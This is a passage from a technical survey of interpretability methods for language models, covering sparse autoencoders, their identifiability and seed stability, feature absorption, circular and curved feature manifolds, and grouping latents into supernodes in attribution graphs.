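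In the example with three directions, an SAE can use d_1, d_2 and d_3 for both the encoder and the decoder. It then reconstructs any single feature perfectly, but when features 1 and 2 are both active, its latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the correct values. No other encoder weights would handle both cases. The first latent would have to be 1 at d_1, d_1 + d_2 and d_1 + d_3. Because these three points are in a plane but not on a line, a linear function that is 1 at all of them is 1 everywhere in the plane, including at d_2, where the first latent should be 0. A simple encoder can therefore give the wrong values even with the right dictionary.

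One neuron can contribute to thousands of latents. SAEs are meant to capture this overlap, so they have no step like the integer program of Subramanyan and colleagues, which let each gate belong to only one module.

The training objective doesn't assign meanings to latents, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a latent most and have a language model describe what they have in common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested such descriptions by having a second language model use them to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. Half of these texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. This doesn't test whether the network uses the latent, so researchers intervene on it, for instance by setting it to 0. They also replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse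 the network predicts text.

### When the directions are unique

Suppose an SAE reconstructs a layer well. It could still have the wrong directions, if other dictionaries reconstruct the layer equally well.

Without sparsity, there are always infinitely many such dictionaries. For any invertible matrix M,

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z),

so the directions DM with the activations M⁻¹z give exactly the same reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about networks. If someone transforms the vectors that represent words by M and applies M⁻¹ just before the next weights, the result is an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

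Sparsity can rule out most of these alternatives. For example, if two neurons represent two features with orthogonal directions, and only one feature is active at a time, all activations lie on two lines. A dictionary with one direction along each line can represent each activation with one latent, while a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two. If only one latent may be active, the first dictionary is the only solution, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

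Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version of this. Suppose every activation is exactly h = Az, where the dictionary A has m columns and at most k entries of z are not 0. The theorem has two further conditions:

1. No two different codes z with at most k active entries give the same activation. (This holds if any 2k columns of A are linearly independent.)
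2. For every possible set of k columns, the data include at least k + 1 activations that use this set, with randomly drawn coefficients.

Then, with probability 1, any dictionary with m columns that reproduces the data exactly, using at most k columns for each data point, is the same as A except for the order and scale of the columns.

For k = 1, this holds because the activations lie on m different lines, and a dictionary with m columns can cover them only by placing one column on each. The three directions at 120 degrees meet the first condition for k = 1, since no two of them lie on the same line. They fail it for k = 2 because d_1 + d_2 = −d_3, so the same activation has two codes. Most SAEs would exclude the second code because their latents cannot be negative, but the theorem does not assume nonnegative codes.

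Real activations may break nearly every condition:

- SAEs do not reproduce activations exactly.
- Nobody knows the true number of features, or how many are active at once.
- Some features may never occur together, and others may always do so.
- A network may represent some properties in ways that are not sums of fixed directions.

The theorem also assumes an unrealistic amount of data, since a dictionary with 4,096 directions, 40 of them active at a time, has about 3 × 10^96 possible sets of active directions. A smaller dataset might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Even if the solution is unique, training may not find it, because the loss has many local optima where training can stop.

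Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a more realistic version that allows small reconstruction errors. This version requires directions to be nearly orthogonal only in combinations that occur in the data. But it also requires that, for every latent, there are two inputs that share it and no other latent. A feature that occurs only together with a second feature cannot meet this condition.

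They also showed that for some dictionaries, two encoders can achieve the same accuracy but activate different latents on the same inputs, so finding the dictionary does not always determine which latents activate.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK SAE to bring it closer to the theory. Their full version allows negative latents, penalizes overlap between directions that are active together, and uses an encoder that corrects its answer in five rounds. To test it, they trained several copies and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions of length 1. They also measured overlap, the number of latents active in both copies divided by the number active in either:

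| Data | SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Artificial | Full version | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative latents only | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M | Full version | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the copies of the full version were practically identical. (The comparison with TopK is a little unfair, since the artificial features could be negative and TopK latents cannot.) On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the full version had the lowest reconstruction error but was no more consistent than an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to training, which apparently still ends in different solutions. That is plausible, but the result would be much the same if the model's activations had no unique sparse description.

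Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200, although the SAE types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, TopK recovered 43% and three other types recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, even when every feature is a direction.

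### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the data determined the dictionary, changing the seed would make little difference. Consistent with this, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports very similar results from two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a much larger effect. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Since the latents have no natural order, an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared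 if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to describe, but one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that other SAE could have missed the feature.

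The type of SAE explains part of the disagreement with earlier work. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and smaller dictionaries more consistent than larger ones. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defense in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

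Removing stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose this ratio because the unstable latents were active less than half as often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones.

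Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same small part of the activation space. Suppose a network represents the hours on a clock as points on a circle. One SAE could place three latents at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another could place them at 2, 6 and 10 o'clock. The closest latents from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.5, so none of them match, yet both sets cover the same plane. In an artificial test, they put 20 of 100 features into one plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always found the other 80, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

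The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of different SAEs covered approximately the same space. This supports the explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not apply to every unstable latent. Where it does apply, two SAEs can learn different directions without either being wrong, much as two designers can divide the same flip-flops into different registers. The explanation also suggests treating latents in the same plane as one larger group.

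Several changes make SAEs more consistent, some of them at a price:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

Longer training helped, but about 8% of the latents in the TopK SAE were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success when they collected latents from many SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proposes giving the latents a fixed order, so that the first few must provide a rough reconstruction and later ones add detail.

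### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects the latents. Leask and colleagues recount that Bricken and colleagues found a latent for text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. This could mean that larger SAEs simply show more detail.

But the sparsity penalty also rewards larger SAEs for combining separate features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes as six orthogonal directions. For a blue square, an SAE with six latents activates "blue" and "square" at 1 each, so the sum in the penalty is 2. A larger SAE can have a latent for blue squares, with the direction (blue + square)/√2. Activating this latent alone at √2, or about 1.41, gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. With nine latents of this kind, the SAE can represent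 every colored shape more sparsely but has no latent for "blue".

Leask and colleagues tested what larger SAEs add by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstruction, because they captured information it had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Latents with a higher similarity mostly made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then included the same information twice. These latents had to replace old ones instead, and some were similar to several old latents, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square" latents.

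Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one, to express the first SAE's 49,152 latents as combinations of 2,304 more basic ones. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully capture the original latents.

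They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They still think SAEs can be useful and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a less visible problem that arises when one feature always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An ideal SAE would activate one latent for each feature. As with the blue square, however, the SAE can lower its penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the general latent off for this word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent absorbs part of the general feature.

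They first produced it in a toy model with four orthogonal features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both, and the direction of the second latent became a mixture of the two features. The other two latents remained correct.

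The same thing happened in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. It responded to most of these words but not to "short". Another latent, for the word "short", was active instead, and setting it to 0 made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on labeled examples to find the "starts with S" direction. When they removed this direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model therefore still used the general feature for this word, but the SAE had put it in the "short" latent instead of the "starts with S" latent.

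Such an error is easy to miss because the texts that activate a latent most strongly don't include the cases where it should have been active but wasn't. Chanin and colleagues could find the gaps only because the spelling of every word is known. A latent that seemed to detect deception could have similar gaps, but there is no complete list of examples of deception to check it against.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs tested, more often in large and very sparse ones. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. The paper treats ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for words starting with "L" and words starting with "l", as less of a problem because a researcher can find both latents and combine them. It also suggests that absorption could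 be useful. An absorbing latent's encoder responds only to "short", but its decoder writes both "short" and "starts with S". Such a mismatch might reveal that one feature implies another.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network has learned no features, so an SAE trained on one should not find many meaningful latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the trained weights with random numbers.

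Descriptions of latents from random networks scored noticeably lower than those from trained networks for the smaller models, but about the same for the largest. As a control, the researchers fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

One possible explanation is that text is sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this sparsity. An SAE can then find a latent for the word "percent", and the latent's description will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about percentages. Consistent with this, most latents from random networks responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. The usual score does not reflect this difference because a simple description can be just as accurate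 as an abstract one.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and put the randomness into the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed. In another, they could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Close to random start | Fixed random |
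|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of descriptions (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Detecting a concept from one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The second version is less random than it sounds. If r is the random starting direction and t is any direction orthogonal to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6t satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to t. Each latent could therefore align substantially with a real feature. The fixed directions are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. They did equally well at detecting concepts, probably because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 latents by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as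 a rejection of SAEs.

Stability across seeds seems to be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, very few latents reappeared from one seed to the next, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. But stable latents can also be wrong. Absorption comes from the training objective, which is the same for every seed, so all 96 SAEs could have a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short".

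## Grouping features into multi-dimensional features and supernodes

An SAE groups neurons into latents, but the latents may need grouping again. For *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during", and looked for a latent that was active on all twelve. They found only latents that were active on some of the prompts, and these became more specific as the dictionary grew. A researcher who wants to know when the model is about to write "during" therefore has to decide which latents belong together.

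Some latents belong together because they are active at the same time and have similar effects. Others belong together even though they are active at different times, like latents for different hours on a clock. A method that finds one kind of group can easily miss the other.

### When several dimensions form one feature

A position on a clock face takes two numbers to represent, so a single direction isn't enough. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows features with several dimensions. When a d-dimensional feature is active, its value is a list of d numbers.

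Without some restriction, any two features would count as one feature with two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude could be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, whose parts are never active at the same time. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

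The coordinates of points on a circle depend on each other however one rotates the axes, because x² + y² = 1 leaves at most two possible values of y for each x. A straight line also crosses a circle at most twice, so if the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, no coordinate can be 0 for more than two of them. By contrast, if each of seven dog breeds has its own coordinate, that coordinate is 0 for the other six breeds. Real activations never show exact independence or exact zeros, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come to each. For a two-dimensional feature, one index is the lowest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, and the other is the largest fraction of points that lie close to a single line.

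By this definition, many registers would not be single features. If all values of a 4-bit word are equally common, its bits are independent and the word reduces to four one-bit features. A hardware decoder sets only one of its outputs to 1 at a time, so the outputs reduce in the same way as the dog breeds. A designer groups the bits of a word because the circuit operates on them together, but the definition is based only on the statistics of the values. Engels and colleagues list the lack of an intervention test as one of the definition's limitations.

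### Finding circles among latents

An SAE can represent a circle with only three latents, but the sparsity penalty favors more. Take a point on a circle of radius 1, halfway between the directions of two neighboring latents. The SAE can reconstruct the point by activating both latents equally. If the angle between them is δ, their activations add up to 1/cos(δ/2):

| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbors | Sum of activations |
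|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 120° | 2.00 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 6 | 60° | 1.15 |
| 12 | 30° | 1.04 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Adding latents lowers the penalty, though the reduction soon becomes very small. It also makes neighboring directions more similar, and Engels and colleagues use this similarity to find the group. In the simpler of their two methods, they connect every pair of latents whose directions have a cosine similarity above some threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster. With 12 latents and a threshold of 0.8, each latent connects only to its two neighbors (similarity 0.87), but these connections link the whole circle into one cluster. With six latents, neighbors have a similarity of 0.5, so the method would find no group at this threshold.

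For each cluster, they then reconstructed the activations from that cluster's latents alone and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger language model, the days and months did too.

Engels and colleagues first spotted the three GPT-2 clusters by eye. When they ranked 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so a researcher using the indices would have found them fairly quickly. When they combined the indices differently, the months fell to 105th. They do not know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. There may not be many, most may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

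Shapes other than circles are also worth looking for. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* introduces a method for comparing candidate shapes, and reports that features related to time can form circles, lines or clusters.

### Moving a day around the circle

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. There were 49 questions about days and 144 about months:

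| Model | Days | Months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

In the other two models, the researchers moved the starting day or month to a different point on the circle and set the rest of the layer's activation to its average. They did this 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months, and measured how far the model's output shifted from the original answer toward the one that fits the new starting point. In early layers, the effect was almost as large as when they replaced the layer's whole activation with the one from a question about the new day or month. This is good evidence that the circle carries most of the information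 the model uses about the starting point.

For these experiments, they had fitted the circle to labeled examples. They also tried the plane that the clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral, with the following average differences between the logits of the original and the new answer. Negative values mean that the model now prefers the new one:

| Source of the plane | Applied to layer 8 | Applied to layer 6 |
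|---|---:|---:|
| Labeled examples from layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Clustered latents from layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The clustered plane worked slightly worse in its own layer but much better in the other, so it may be closer to what the model uses.

Positions between the days also have meaning. The point for Monday moved toward Tuesday when the text included "very late" and toward Sunday when it included "very early". Seven separate on/off features could not represent these intermediate positions.

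### A curve that counts characters

Lines in emails and source code often have a limited width. To continue such a text, a model must recognize when the next word won't fit on the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters are already in the line.

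Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents for the character count. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases, and two or three latents are usually active at a time.

They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance between them. The count alone gives the position on the curve. Researchers call such a continuous shape a feature manifold. The directions of the ten latents are spaced out along the curve, and mixtures of neighboring latents approximate the points in between.

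The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate orthogonal direction for each count. A straight line would need either an enormous range of values or very small steps to hold 150 distinguishable positions, and separate directions would take up 150 dimensions. A curve also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one of them. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and one attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full.

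When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains the curve, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a test sentence, they also replaced the average for one count with the average for another within the six dimensions, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, whereas most of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in a plane did not reappear from one seed to the next. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the first latent and so fixes the others. A circle has no starting point, which might explain part of the difference. But some of the ranges overlapped. Three latents covered roughly the same 20 to 45 characters, one for lines of any width, one mainly for long lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

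The latents and the curve both describe the count, but the curve makes the calculation much easier to follow. Gurnee and colleagues call the unnecessary effort of working with many small pieces a "complexity tax". But they found the curve only with the help of the latents. An earlier attempt without them failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong quantities.

Researchers can also easily choose a curve that is too simple. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits a helix to the character counts in one layer of a language model. The helix explains 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

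### Decoder outputs and bits

The bits of a word can take any combination of values, so ten bits can store 1,024 different numbers. Usually two or three of the ten latents for the character count are active at a time, and they always cover neighboring ranges. In this respect they resemble the outputs of a hardware decoder.

| | Bits of a word | Outputs of a decoder | Latents on a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
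| Active at once | Any number | One | Two or three neighbors |
| Values with ten elements | 1,024 | 10 | A continuous range |
| Meaning of an element's position | Place value | Number of the output | Place on the curve |
| If one element is missing | Every pattern has two possible values | One value has no output | One range is poorly represented |

The comparison is inexact because a decoder's outputs never overlap, while neighboring latents can be active together. Their relative strength shows where the count lies between them, so ten latents can distinguish more than ten values. The count is still not very precise. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read it from the activations, the typical error was five characters.

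An analyst who finds a decoder's outputs in a netlist will look for the word at its inputs. For the latents, the counterpart of this word is the position in the six-dimensional subspace, which determines how active each latent is. But here the dictionary's encoder acts like the hardware decoder, and it is part of the researchers' tool, so grouping the latents partly undoes a division that their own method introduced.

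### Evidence for a family of latents

If latents on a curve resemble the outputs of a decoder, researchers could look for them by checking for mutual exclusion, meaning that no two latents in the group are active at once. Subramanyan and colleagues also used mutual exclusion to test for decoders. For latents this is a weak test, because nearly all pairs come close to passing. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in 1,000, they will both be active on only about one token in a million. Mutual exclusion is stronger evidence if the group also covers its subject. For example, a researcher could check whether every mention of a weekday activates at least one latent in the group.

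Co-activation helps to find latents that are neighbors on a curve, because their ranges overlap. Latents at opposite ends of the curve may never be active at the same time, so a method that uses co-activation has to follow chains from one neighbor to the next. Co-activation can also link separate features that occur together, such as "blue" and "square".

Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions has a related difficulty. On the character curve, nearby latents have similar directions, but as the distance between them grows, the similarity becomes negative, then positive again. Comparing latents in pairs could therefore rate two distant latents as more similar than two closer ones. Following chains of neighbors whose similarity exceeds a threshold avoids this if the threshold is high enough.

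Latents can also share causes and effects, which is a cue for grouping them similar to the one used in the common-support test for decoders. For example, latents for different character counts may receive input from the same attention heads and influence the same later latents, though some may strengthen a later latent that others weaken. Researchers trace these influences with attribution graphs.

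### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model produced a particular output token on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input. Its latents can therefore stand in for the layer's computation. In their version, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers of neurons.

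The nodes of the graph are the tokens in the prompt, the active latents, the likely output tokens and the errors that the transcoder leaves unexplained. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of a latent s on a later latent t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the combined weight of all direct paths between them. Adding up all the edges that lead to t gives its input. Unlike the wires in a netlist, these edges describe only one prompt, and they do not explain why the model attends to certain tokens.

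The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the amount of behavior explained by 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The researchers make the graph readable by merging nodes with similar roles into supernodes. In one example, a small research model had to complete the acronym of a fictional organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt already contained the N, and the model correctly added DAG. Three latents were active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. Only the word's initial D matters in this prompt, and all three latents had positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them.

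The simplified graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to latents that promote the whole acronym. "National" has little direct influence, probably because it mainly affects where the model attends.

An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members. For a source supernode S and a target supernode T, it is

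edge(S → T) = Σ e_t · r_t / Σ e_t,

where the sums run over the members t of T. Here r_t is the net share of t's input that comes from S, and e_t is the share that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two members. One receives all its input from outside, 60% of it from S. The other receives 80% of its input from the first member and only 10% from S, so e_t is 0.2. The edge is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1)/1.2, or 0.52, instead of the 0.35 that a simple average would give. A latent that mostly repeats another member counts for less.

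### Merging by hand

The researchers chose the supernodes by hand. Depending on which claim about the mechanism they wanted to illustrate, they merged latents that were active on similar text, had similar edges, or had similar effects on the output. They had tried clustering the latents by direction and by the graph's edges, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

The groups also depend on the prompt. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one supernode included a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. In a text about company mergers, the same latent might belong to a different group. Groups can therefore overlap across prompts even if each latent belongs to only one supernode in each graph.

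To test the acronym graph, the researchers reversed the sign of all activations in a supernode. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents that promote an acronym starting with DA, as the graph predicted. However, the intervention uses the same weights as the graph, so an effect on the next node is almost certain, and effects further along are a better test. The researchers also chose, for each supernode, the range of layers where the intervention affected the output most, which makes the results look somewhat stronger.

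These experiments, like the tests of frequency groups in the addition network, could easily miss a single member that did not belong in its group. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge.

### Merging by description

Manual grouping took Lindsey and colleagues up to two hours per graph when they used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping. GPT-5 mini first described each latent from five texts that activate it and from the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It sorted the 50 most influential latents into named groups, added the rest in batches, and then merged or dropped some groups. Each graph cost between a few cents and about 60 cents.

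Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received the description of a group and had to pick out the member among ten descriptions of latents. In the other, it had to identify the five texts out of ten that activated a member of the group:

| Groups | Picking out a member | Identifying texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Made by people | 67% | 82% |
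| Made by GPT-5 mini from the top 50 latents | 81% | 82% |
| Made by GPT-5 mini from the top 100 latents | 83% | 82% |
| Random | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favors GPT-5 mini because the model formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. People may have grouped two latents because of their edges, even though their descriptions differ. On the test with texts, the model's groups and the people's groups did equally well.

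For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method also produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas when the question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Switching off these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

The method did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. They also report having mistaken a "6 + 9" latent for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because they judged it by the text that followed. A language model that sees only a few such texts can easily make the same mistake.

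*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) seeks better evidence by observing how latents respond to related prompts. It compares the resulting groups only with random ones, because there is no standard method for clustering latents to use as a baseline. All its test questions involve two-step factual recall, like the question about Dallas.

### Merging by causes and effects

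Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group elements by what influences them and what they influence. They apply the method to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, though it would also work with latents. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate how much every input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. They then compare two neurons by the cosine similarity of their inputs, x, and that of their outputs, y. Negative values count as 0, and the overall similarity is the harmonic mean,

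2xy / (x + y).

If x is 0.9 and y is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons therefore need both similar causes and similar effects to score highly, whereas DANA can merge flip-flops that share only their predecessors or only their successors. Arora and colleagues average the similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear, then partition the neurons into a chosen number of groups.

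This method suits neurons that work together, but not related neurons that are active at different times. It defines the similarity of two neurons as 0 if they never appear in the same graph. If a neuron for Texas and one for California never do, they could be grouped only through other neurons that are similar to both.

On the questions about capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering algorithm. But the groups were not clearly separated. With 64 groups, the silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means compact, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones.

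Some of the groups still had the expected effects. For the question about Dallas, the model normally gave Austin a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labeled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and the probability of Oklahoma rose to 22.1%. Without a group for the names of capitals, the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%, apparently because it still identified the state but no longer its capital.

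Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that led the model to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of its responses. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labeled as redirecting the user to safety raised this rate to 88%, as expected. But switching off another group, labeled "medication safety deflection", reduced it to 0%. If that label were right, the rate should have risen. The neurons in this second group clearly influence the answer together, but their label is probably wrong.

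## Grouping by connections inside a neural network

ADAG groups neurons by their causes and effects on particular prompts. A network's weights are the same for every prompt, which makes them the closest counterpart to a netlist's wires, which hardware tools mainly rely on. Sparse autoencoders are trained only on a layer's activations, so they don't use the weights before and after it.

### Why common support fails

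The common-support test groups wires that depend on the same inputs. In an ordinary layer, h = σ(Wx + b), neuron i depends on every input x_j for which the weight W_ij is not 0. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so almost no weight ends up at exactly 0. All neurons in the layer therefore have the same support, and the test puts them all in one group, as DANA's predecessor pass would.

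This leaves only the sizes of the weights as evidence. Take four neurons with four inputs:

| Neuron | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.03 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.80 | 1.10 |

If we ignore weights below 0.1, A and B form one group and C and D another. But real layers have many more inputs, and small weights can add up. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 1 and 767 weights of 0.05. If its inputs are independent and vary equally, the small weights together contribute 767 × 0.05², or about 1.9 times as much variance as the large one. Ignoring them would remove about two thirds of the variance in the neuron's total input.

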